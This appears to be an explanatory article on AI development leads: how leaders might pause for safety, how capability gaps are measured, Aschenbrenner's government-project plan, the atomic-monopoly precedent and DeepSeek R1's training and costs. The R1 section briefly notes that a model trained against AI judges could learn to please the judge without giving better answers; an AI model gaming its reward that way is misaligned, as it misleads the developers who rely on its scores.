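# The lead that AI plans intend to spend on safety

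## What a lead in AI is and how a plan would spend it

A lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is the gap between whoever has the most capable AI models and whoever is trying to catch up, usually stated in months. Several published plans for handling very powerful AI rely on spending a lead, which means that a country or company far enough ahead would slow down at a critical point, do safety work, and speed up again before a less careful rival overtakes it. Some of these plans assume a lead of one to two years, but the gaps researchers measured in 2026 were only months.

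The safety work is mostly alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Developers can't yet do this. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the American AI company Anthropic, writes that uncertainty about alignment is the reason to avoid recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) without human oversight.

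### The basic terms

The frontier consists of the most capable models at a given time. The leader is the country or company at the frontier, and a follower is one trying to catch up.

Compute is computing power, mainly from specialised chips, and developers need huge amounts of it to train and run AI models. They measure training compute in arithmetic operations, and a large model now takes roughly 10^25 or 10^26 of them. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks these numbers, reports in its overview page *AI scaling* that training with more compute, power and data has consistently produced better models.

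That makes chips an obvious thing for a government to withhold. Export controls are US and allied limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, here mainly to China. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes one gap in the controls, which let a Chinese company that could not legally buy a top chip from the American firm Nvidia rent time on one abroad. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department acted against this on 16 November 2026. The department's new rule restricts chip sales to third-party data centers in countries under an arms embargo and adds a licence requirement for five other countries.

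Followers can also learn directly from the leader's models through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) also counts it as distillation when the stronger model only grades the weaker model's answers. Anthropic has repeatedly traced distillation attempts to Chinese labs, but nobody outside those labs knows how much they gained.

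An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers set during training, so that anyone with enough hardware can run it. That can take a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, for example, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Once a model like that is out, every follower with the chips has at least that level of capability, and the developer can't withdraw the model.

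### Putting capability on one scale

To tell how far ahead anyone is, you need a measure of capability that stays useful for years. A single benchmark (a standard test for AI models) can't distinguish between models once they all score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining scores from many benchmarks, 41 in Epoch AI's current description, into one number per model.

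The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark, all at once, from the scores that models actually got. The three are tied together by one equation:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

If a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, it should score 50%. The benchmark's slope sets how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. A model that rises from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. So the same 10-point lead can look small or large depending on the benchmark.

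Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing the scores of two models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released in June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (released in August 2025) at 150. Every other score is an estimate with a range around it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, also proposes using such scores to detect sudden accelerations in progress, which could happen if AI took over AI research.

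*General capability*, an essay on why capability has no good vertical axis, compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't the same amount of "smarter" as the step from 85 to 100. The size of the intervals comes from modelling assumptions, so an 8-point gap today may not represent the same difference in capability as an 8-point gap in 2024.

### Whose lead?

A lead in AI can be between countries or between companies, and the two can differ greatly in size. In June 2026, the United States led China by about 9 points on Epoch AI's scores, while Anthropic led OpenAI by less than one point, far inside the margin of error. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, scored 162.5. OpenAI's best model at the time, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 161.7, and the best Chinese model in the same data, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, scored 153.6.

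This difference is crucial for a plan. If Anthropic had stopped work that month to do safety research, it could not have used the 9 points, because OpenAI was so close to it. A country can spend its lead only if something holds back all of its companies together, such as a law, a merger or an agreement among them.

Both of those comparisons use released models, since outsiders can only test what they can access. Companies also have unreleased models that their own staff use, and these can be well ahead. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but scaling01 notes that, according to the model's documentation, employees had access from 24 February, six weeks earlier. The February version may not have been the same model. The analyst also suspects that American labs were holding back stronger models in the summer of 2026, partly because the legal situation for releases was unclear.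 Chinese labs may have unreleased models too, so the gap could be wider or narrower than the public one once unreleased models are counted.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* concedes that the world currently can't see what is going on inside AI labs. This is a problem because the gap that matters for a safety pause is probably the one between labs' internal models. The leader would be pausing over a model in its own data center, which staff can use to help build the next one long before any customer sees it. An unreleased model is also harder to copy, because a follower can't distill it without stealing the weights.

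### Three ways to state the gap

The most natural way to measure a lead is as a calendar lag, the number of months the follower is behind. scaling01 points out that this can mean two things. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now, and the forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. When Kimi K3 came out, scaling01 fitted trend lines to a preliminary score and got a backward-looking gap of about six months, but a forward-looking gap of eleven months between the launch of Mythos Preview and the first Chinese model at its estimated level. News stories nearly always report the backward-looking gap. A leader who is thinking of stopping needs the forward-looking one, which is a forecast and much less certain.

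A lead can also be a difference in score. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). At that rate one point takes a bit under four weeks, so you can convert a score gap into months, though only roughly. Epoch AI puts the average gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones since January 2026 at four months, and also at 8 points. At 14 points a year, 8 points should be nearly seven months. Progress comes in jumps, which probably explains part of the mismatch. When the leader releases a much better model, the score gap widens at once, but the gap in months doesn't, because it is counted from the date the leader passed the follower's current level.

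A lead can also be in inputs, such as chips, researchers or money. An input lead appeals to planners because a follower can quickly copy an idea but not a data center. But it is a poor guide to capability. Epoch AI estimates that Elon Musk's xAI used 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 to train GPT-5. Epoch AI labels both figures speculative, but if they are roughly right, Grok 4 used more than seven times as much training compute as GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored higher.

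Anthropic's recent disclosures support the same conclusion. The company used no more than about 10^26 operations for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, saw this as bad news for any agreement that relies on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to train a dangerous model. A commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more. Either way, a big advantage in chips doesn't translate into a fixed number of months of lead, though it does have other benefits, such as letting a developer run more copies of a model at higher speed.

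### What it costs to slow down

The following example illustrates the simple arithmetic of spending a lead. It does not come from any of the published plans.

Suppose the leader is L months ahead, and both sides normally improve at the same speed. For T months the leader works at a fraction p of its normal speed, where p = 0 is a full stop. The follower meanwhile works at a fraction f of its own normal speed. The leader makes pT months' worth of ordinary progress in that time and the follower makes fT. The lead afterwards is:

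L + T(p − f)

If a leader that is 24 months ahead stops completely for six months while the follower continues at full speed, the lead shrinks to 24 + 6(0 − 1) = 18 months. The leader gains six months for safety work and is still far ahead.

If the leader started 4 months ahead, its lead is now 4 − 6 = −2 months, so it is two months behind. The follower was the first to reach whatever level of capability the leader was worried about, and whether that goes well depends on the follower's precautions.

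But suppose the follower had been copying the leader, and drops to half speed when there is nothing new to copy. Then f = 0.5, and after six months the leader is still ahead by 4 − 3 = 1 month.

If the leader stops completely, the follower catches up after L/f months. That is 24 months in the opening example, 4 months for the short lead against an independent follower, and 8 months for the short lead against a copier. So f matters as much as L, and it is much harder to observe. It could be close to zero if the follower also decides to stop, out of fear or under an agreement. It could be above 1 if the follower's government sees an opportunity and spends heavily. People who disagree about whether one country should pause alone often do so because they expect different values of f.

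A leader can slow down without stopping completely. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives example figures for a company that devotes 20% of its compute to making models more capable, instead of the 66% it would devote without a slowdown. If research speed were exactly proportional to compute, which it surely isn't, p would be about 0.3. Six months at that speed, against a follower at full speed, would shrink the lead by 4.2 months, slightly more than a leader with 4 months has.

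This covers only how much of its lead a plan would use. How much alignment research would get done in six months, and whether it would be enough, is a separate and harder question.

### Where the lead comes from, and when to use it

The formula treats all four-month leads the same. Zach Stein-Perlman, who has written at length about slowing AI, thinks this is a mistake, and that the size of a lead is probably the wrong focus unless you also know its source.

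If a lead grows because every lab except the leader slows down, that seems good, provided the leader takes the danger seriously and would stop in time. If it grows by the same amount because the leader speeds up, that could be good too, but rivals may copy what worked or feel pushed to go faster themselves. The lead is then smaller than it looks, and dangerous AI arrives sooner for everyone. Stein-Perlman therefore distinguishes the current lead, which people can observe, from the ultimate lead, at the point where it matters.

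The same reasoning applies to policies that slow AI down. A temporary ban on training runs above a certain size mostly affects the leader, so it shrinks the lead. Making compute more expensive slows everyone by roughly the same amount. Keeping research ideas from spreading slows the followers, which adds to the lead. A lead that rests on chips the follower can't get should also keep the formula's f low during a pause. But if the lead rests on a secret, one leak can erase it before anyone has used any of it.

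Stein-Perlman also argues that a month close to dangerous capability is worth more than a month earlier on. By then researchers can experiment on models that resemble the dangerous ones instead of guessing what those will look like. The models are also more useful for research, and governments and companies are more likely to be paying attention. The developer can also do the extra work of making a particular model safe, which it can't do before that model exists. Stein-Perlman therefore considers it a bad idea for a careful lab to slow down early and alone. The lab would use up its lead for a small delay, then be too far behind to influence what happens when models become dangerous.

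AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists a blunt version of this strategy among objections to slowing AI: "get as close to dangerous AI as possible and then stop". There is no agreed test for how close a lab is. A lab may build dangerous AI while waiting for certainty, or use up its four-month lead on a false alarm if it stops at the first alarming result. Stopping may also get harder with time. Stein-Perlman expects a clearer view of the risk to help near the end, but also expects stronger commercial incentives to continue by then.

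## Aschenbrenner's government project and the atomic precedent

*Situational Awareness* (2024), a book-length essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, contains probably the best-known plan that depends on a lead. Aschenbrenner expects AI systems to match human AI researchers by about 2027 and then to improve themselves very quickly into superintelligence (AI vastly smarter than any person). He wants the United States and its allies to get there well ahead of China through a government project, and to use part of their lead to work on safety. Kannegieter (2024) objected that the early date rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny, but the plan would work much the same way if superintelligence came a few years later.

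### How AI research would speed itself up

In the chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimates that better algorithms make training more efficient by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly a factor of three. A few hundred researchers at a leading lab can sustain that pace. Once AI can do the job, he thinks a lab could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million of these researchers.

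He estimates that research would go ten times faster, rather than a million times, because all these AI researchers would have to share a limited amount of compute for their experiments. The speedup would come from choosing better experiments and wasting fewer runs on bugs. Ten years of ordinary progress would then fit into one year or less. At half an order of magnitude per ordinary year, that is five orders of magnitude, or a 100,000-fold gain. He compares this "intelligence explosion" to the scale-up from GPT-2, which could barely string together a few plausible sentences, to GPT-4.

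The tenfold figure is a judgment and could be too high. Aschenbrenner credits his friend James Bradbury with perhaps the best counterargument he has heard, which is to ask why the tens of thousands of academics in machine learning contribute so little to progress at the leading labs if more research effort speeds up progress so much. Aschenbrenner also accepts that the last tenth of a researcher's job may be hard to automate, which he thinks would delay the speedup by a couple of years.

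If Aschenbrenner is right about the speed of automated research, a short lead in time becomes a very large lead in capability, but the leader gets no extra time. At ten times the normal pace, a two-month lead equals 20 months of ordinary progress. But a follower that has also automated its research makes that progress in two months, so a leader that stops to do safety work still has only two months before the follower catches up.

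### Two years against two months

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, his chapter on China, Aschenbrenner describes a healthy lead as about two years and contrasts it with a lead of two months, which would leave no margin for safety. *Lock Down the Labs*, his chapter on security, contrasts one to two years with one to two months. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, released with the essay, Patel doubted that the lead would be two years. Aschenbrenner replied that even six months or a year would make a huge difference, but he called a three-month lead incredibly dangerous. He offers no calculation for any of these thresholds.

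The safety work Aschenbrenner has in mind would take much less than two years. His main example is a 6-month delay in the middle of the intelligence explosion to get more assurance that the next systems are safe. Another option is to move a large fraction of compute from capabilities to alignment. A developer with a 2-year lead could easily stay ahead through a complete 6-month stop, but one with a 2-month lead would be behind for the last four months of the stop if its follower continued at full speed.

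Aschenbrenner wants most of the two years for building defences against new weapons that superintelligence might make possible, and for giving officials time to make decisions while the technology changes every week. He also wants the American advantage to be so obvious that China would rather negotiate than race.

### Where the lead would come from

The United States didn't clearly have a two-year lead in mid-2024. Aschenbrenner's example of a good Chinese model, Yi-Large, reached the GPT-4 class a little over a year after OpenAI released GPT-4. He expected the gap to grow if American labs protected their methods, since they had published most of them until recently.

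Most of his planned lead depends on these algorithmic secrets. He estimates that stealing them would help China as much as having a computing cluster at least ten times larger, while export controls raise the cost of compute for Chinese labs perhaps threefold. He doubts that a chip shortage would hold China back for long. When he wrote, China could already make usable AI chips, and in a decade it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, so he thinks it might build bigger data centers.

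Keeping the secrets would require data centers with no outside connection and the physical security of a military base. Researchers would need intensive vetting and would work in rooms designed for classified material. These measures would slow them down, but Aschenbrenner argues that it is better for the country to progress at 90% speed and keep the results than to go at full speed and have rivals steal everything.

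It isn't clear that anyone can keep this kind of secret. The research organisation RAND points out that algorithmic insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, which makes them far harder to contain than a model's weights. Aschenbrenner replies that probably only dozens of people at a lab need the key details of a given breakthrough. He also notes that some trading firms keep their advantage for years, although an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation.

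Keeping a method secret doesn't stop a rival from discovering it independently. Patel asked why China would manage the difficult engineering of large training runs but fail to find the next important method. Aschenbrenner began his answer with "I don't know", then gave the atomic bomb as an example. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite would work in a reactor, and reluctantly agreed not to publish. German scientists had measured graphite incorrectly and chose heavy water instead, a choice that Aschenbrenner believes doomed their project. Secrecy worked in this case, but it also depended on the German mistake. An early test for AI came seven months after the essay, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1.

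### The Project

A national lead is of little use for safety if American companies are racing each other. In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner argues that Western labs would have to coordinate to "spend some of our lead", and that commercial competition could otherwise push all of them to keep going. He predicts that some form of government project will exist by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location. The legal form might be closer to a defence contract than to nationalisation.

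He presents this mainly as a forecast. *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* accepts his premises about the technology and its military importance, but disputes that a government takeover follows from them. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post that checks his predictions, found that by May 2026 the labs had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions, democracies had not formed a coalition, and export controls had loosened. The government could still act by 2028, but Aschenbrenner thought it would need a couple of years beforehand to improve security and get a merged lab working, and most of that time is gone.

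Taking over the labs also wouldn't make them secure. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that data centers depend on foreign components that could hide tools for surveillance or sabotage, and that moving these supply chains to the United States will take years. A project that started in a hurry would have to use the existing hardware.

### Whether the project would create its own rival

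*Against Aschenbrenner* argues that Aschenbrenner's essay helps to bring about the dangerous race it describes by treating AI as a matter of national security. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* similarly argues that if China isn't really racing, an American crash programme could persuade it to start. China, as the follower, would then move faster than it otherwise would have.

Aschenbrenner answers that the Chinese government will notice anyway, once AI companies earn and spend enormous sums. He admitted to Patel that he didn't want to alert it further, and that he probably wouldn't be talking about the subject if the labs were already secure. His answer is a reasonable defence of publishing an essay but a weaker defence of the Project, because merging the leading labs with trillions in public money would be a much stronger signal than anything he could write.

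A rival might also respond with an attack. Patel asked why China, if it expected to lose, wouldn't invade Taiwan or destroy an American data center first. Aschenbrenner replied that the United States would probably have to threaten nuclear retaliation to protect its data centers, which he called a terrible option.

*‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* also asks what the United States would do with a lead of a year or two before China catches up. Aschenbrenner would use it to make a deal with China. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on dangerous uses. In the interview, he added that the two sides would agree on a ratio of compute between them.

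Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty before that point is fanciful. If being a few months ahead could be decisive, each side would have too much to gain by breaking the agreement in secret. Patel objected that large data centers are visible from space and easy to destroy, which should make cheating risky. Aschenbrenner thinks this vulnerability makes things worse, because the side that is behind would be tempted to strike first.

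This leaves him with no real plan for a short lead. With a lead of only two months, he writes, the United States would "almost certainly race, no holds barred". He hopes the United States will get the longer lead and then repeat what he believes it did with nuclear weapons, when it offered help with peaceful uses in exchange for non-proliferation.

### How long people thought the atomic monopoly would last

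The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949, so the American monopoly lasted four years and six weeks. American officials and scientists had given very different estimates of how long it would last.

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the government's senior science advisers, September 1944 | Three or four years for any country with good scientific and technical resources to reach the American position |
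| General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, 1945 | Up to 20 years |
| Franck Report, by scientists on the project, June 1945 | Three or four years to overcome the head start, or eight to ten to draw level if America kept working hard |
| Central Intelligence Group, October 1946 | A Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953 |
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), 1948 and 1949 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |

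The scientists' estimate was close, largely because they thought there was little to keep secret. Soviet physicists understood nuclear fission, and Hiroshima had proved that a bomb was possible. Groves counted on Soviet industry being backward and uranium being scarce. As Patel mentions in the interview, Groves hoped to secure the rights to every uranium deposit in the world, without realising how much the Soviet Union had.

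On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet atomic test, the CIA repeated its estimate that the Soviet Union would have a bomb in mid-1953. American aircraft had already collected radioactive debris from the test, and President Truman announced the explosion on 23 September. The CIA had worked on this question for years, and its estimate was still wrong by almost four years. An AI project that planned to spend its lead on safety would have to make the same kind of estimate about a rival's unreleased models.

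In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years in building an atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project designed the American bomb at Los Alamos, a town that appeared on no map, and AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes families arriving there under code names. But the physicist Klaus Fuchs worked there, and in 1945 he gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of it.

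This partly supports Aschenbrenner. Better security at Los Alamos might have added one to two years to the American lead, which is the amount of lead he wants. It would not have produced a lead close to Groves's 20 years, because Soviet scientists could have built a bomb without Fuchs. They had a better design of their own, which they tested in 1951. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the project for Stalin, insisted on using the American design first because it was known to work.

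The Soviet effort also supports the critics who worry about provoking a rival. It was small during the war, but on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put Beria in charge of a crash programme with almost unlimited resources. However, destroying a city is a greater provocation than funding a research project.

### The deal that failed

The United States tried to use its atomic monopoly to get international control. In March 1946 a group led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants. The group didn't think inspections would be enough, because a country with its own plants could switch them to making bombs.

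Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He wanted penalties for violators that no country could veto, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed banning the bomb and destroying all existing ones first. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach at the end of the year by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further without Soviet agreement.

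Each side wanted the other to give something up first. The Americans didn't want to disarm before they could check what the Soviet Union was doing, and Stalin didn't want to stop work on a bomb when he was a few years from having one. A leader in AI would face the same problem if the follower believed it could still catch up.

Aschenbrenner could fairly reply that the American lead in 1946 wasn't decisive. The United States had only about nine bombs in the middle of that year, whereas he expects two years of superintelligence to make a rival's whole military obsolete. The Soviet refusal therefore doesn't prove that China would refuse. But his deal depends on the follower recognising that it has lost and accepting this without attacking, and having the bomb first did not achieve that in 1946.

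The arrangements he cites as models also don't fit the story very well. President Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace, an offer to help other countries with civilian nuclear technology, in December 1953, and countries began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. By then five countries had nuclear weapons, and the United States negotiated the treaty together with the Soviet Union. The treaty reflected their shared interest in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons more than it reflected one country's lead.

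Aschenbrenner models the inner group of allies on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States pooled their atomic work. Congress ended most of that cooperation with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in October 1952.

### Other races, and how far they apply to software

The atomic monopoly was unusually long. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists when different countries acquired six strategic technologies. He wanted to know whether the first project to build superintelligence could gain what he calls a decisive strategic advantage. *Counter-considerations on AI Arms Races* quotes his definition of the term, which is enough superiority "to achieve complete world domination".

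| Technology | First | Second | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 years |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | Under 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 1 year |
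| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 5 years |

Four of the six gaps are a year or less, so a two-year lead would be longer than usual. But the gaps depend on what counts as having the technology. The Soviet device of 1953 was much weaker than the American one and used a different design. The Soviet Union didn't test a true two-stage hydrogen bomb until 1955, which would make that gap three years. The Soviet Union flew an intercontinental missile in 1957, before the United States did.

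Bostrom compares these gaps with how long the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take. If it took days, the leader would probably finish before anyone else started, whereas decades would give followers plenty of time to catch up. Aschenbrenner expects a year or less, which falls in between, so a lead of a few months might be decisive or might disappear.

Gaps are likely to be shorter in software. Someone who copies a file has a working copy immediately, while the Soviet Union still had years of industrial work to do after receiving Fuchs's information. Followers can also distill any model that the leader sells access to. But AI has no single endpoint like a first nuclear test, so a follower may reach last year's frontier quickly and still be behind.

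Compute is the closest thing in AI to the slow part of the atomic project. Soviet engineers had to find uranium and build a reactor to make plutonium, and their production reactor started only in June 1948. A country without enough advanced chips could face a similar delay, but Aschenbrenner expects China to overcome that shortage. He relies more on keeping algorithms secret to protect the lead, but Holloway's estimate suggests that secrecy contributed less to the American lead than the time the Soviets needed to build their plants.

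## DeepSeek R1 and how a follower catches up

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that roughly matched o1, OpenAI's best public model, in mathematics and competitive programming. OpenAI had shown a first version of o1 four months earlier and said little about how it worked. R1 is probably the best-documented case of a follower catching up in AI, because DeepSeek published most of its method.

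OpenAI released that first version, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. It writes out its intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives results on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high school students. With one attempt per problem, the older GPT-4o solved 9%, o1-preview solved 45%, and a stronger o1 that OpenAI hadn't yet released solved 74%. VentureBeat (2024) reported that OpenAI launched the full o1 on 5 December. DeepSeek released V3, an ordinary language model, later that month.

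### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek built R1 from V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that it had trained only to predict text, using 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). V3-Base is a mixture of experts, a network with many specialised parts, only a few of which work on each token. About 37 billion parameters are active at a time, which saves a lot of compute.

The next step was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained this way without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program rewarded answers for being correct and for using the right format. It checked correctness by, for example, comparing a mathematical result with the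 known answer or running code against tests.

DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares the 16 answers with one another. If answer i gets reward r_i, its "advantage" is:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question. The older standard algorithm, PPO, needs a second model of similar size to estimate how well an answer is going, and GRPO saves the compute that model would use.

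After 10,400 training steps with 32 questions each, R1-Zero's score on the AIME had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers had also become much longer, with more checking and backtracking, although DeepSeek had only rewarded correct results and formatting. But R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek used it to help build a better model, R1, in four stages:

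1. DeepSeek took thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions, had people and V3 rewrite them in a readable style, and fine-tuned V3-Base on them.
2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. It generated many answers with the resulting model and kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole set.
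4. It did a final 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. In the last 400, AI judges also scored general answers for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek kept this part short because the model could learn to please a judge without giving better answers.

### Scores and cost

| Test | o1-preview | o1 | DeepSeek-V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 44.6% | 79.2% | 39.2% | 79.8% |
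| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.3% | 75.7% | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1,258 | 2,061 | 1,134 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | – | 48.9% | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | – | 47.0% | 24.9% | 30.1% |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics, but it scored slightly below even o1-preview on the science test and answered far fewer factual questions correctly than o1. DeepSeek had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China, so it took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports instead of testing the two models side by side. Ordinary users compared them in blind votes on the website Chatbot Arena. Four days after its release, R1 shared first place there with o1 and a Google model when scores were adjusted for writing style.

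The widely quoted cost of about $6 million is for V3. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and used 2.788 million chip-hours, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Turning V3-Base into R1 took another 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000. DeepSeek ran 512 chips for 198 hours to train R1-Zero and for about 80 hours to train R1, less than two weeks in total. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek first disclosed the $294,000 in September 2025, in the peer-reviewed version of its R1 paper in *Nature*.

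These figures cover only the final training. The V3 figure excludes earlier research and the experiments DeepSeek ran to choose the model's design and data. The R1 figure excludes trials on a smaller model, and neither figure covers salaries. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips of the H800's generation, worth on the order of $1 billion. If so, the V3 run used about 4% of them.

Some people suspected that DeepSeek had understated the compute used for even the final run, but Epoch AI considers this implausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts about 2.5 million chip-hours from V3's size and amount of training data, close to the reported number. Outsiders can verify the model's size but not how much text DeepSeek trained it on, so this check isn't fully independent.

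### One month behind or ten

Many people took R1 to mean that the American lead had collapsed. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* called R1 a true replication of o1, and a page of technical notes titled *DeepSeek R1* emphasised that it came only one month after the version of o1 DeepSeek compared it with. Nvidia's share price fell about 17%. Scientific American covered a report on the state of AI which found that the US lead in model quality had disappeared, after Chinese models had trailed by nearly 20 percentage points on a major test in 2023.

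Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disagreed. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, written in late January 2025, he argues that V3 was the real innovation and compares it with his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote, and DeepSeek had trained V3 in November and December 2024. He concludes that V3 came close to American models 7 to 10 months older. He also writes that Sonnet was still notably better on many tests, so strictly speaking the lag was longer.

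He guesses that the cost of reaching a given capability falls about fourfold a year. By early 2025, a model as good as Sonnet should therefore have cost three to four times less to train than Sonnet did. He judges V3 to be worse by another factor of two, so a model like it should have been about eight times cheaper. He says only that Sonnet cost "a few $10M's". If it cost $30 million, V3 was about five times cheaper, so DeepSeek was doing no better than the trend. In his view, the new development was that a Chinese company was the first to show the expected saving.

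Amodei conceded more about R1, which he thought essentially replicated o1. He attributed this to a temporary "crossover point". Reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, and any company with a good base model could afford that. He expected this opportunity to end quickly as spending rose to hundreds of millions. The blogger thezvi, in *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment*, agrees that the timing made DeepSeek look stronger than it was, and writes that within two weeks American labs were very clearly still ahead. But followers could still produce good reasoning models later, and in 2026 the best open-weight ones were only months behind.

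Amodei wasn't neutral, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he was campaigning for tighter export controls. Outsiders also can't check his cost comparison without Sonnet's exact cost. But his estimate of the lag fits independent evidence from Epoch AI, which finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four.

| Comparison | Lag |
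|---|---|
| December version of o1 to R1 | 1 month |
| Full release of o1 to R1 | 6½ weeks |
| Release of o1-preview to R1 | Just over 4 months |
| Release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to V3 | 6 months |
| Training of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to training of V3 | 7 to 10 months |

The numbers differ because people compared different models and started counting at different events. The one-month figure is the least useful. In September, OpenAI already had a version of o1 that scored 74% on the AIME, and DeepSeek didn't build R1 in the month before its release. The December V3 report mentions that DeepSeek had already used a model from the R1 series to improve V3.

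Four months is a better estimate of how long it took to copy a new method after OpenAI had shown that it worked. The 7 to 10 months are the lag in general capability between ordinary language models. The four-month figure is probably more relevant to a leader that plans to pause after a breakthrough, and it is close to the three-month lead that Aschenbrenner called incredibly dangerous.

### Why following is faster than leading

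A follower saves a lot of time just by knowing that something works, as Soviet physicists knew after Hiroshima that an atomic bomb did. OpenAI's announcement of o1 included charts in which the model's AIME score rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. Every competitor could see from these charts that this line of research was worth a large investment, even though OpenAI didn't publish its method. Until then, a lab had to choose among many ideas, most of which would probably have failed.

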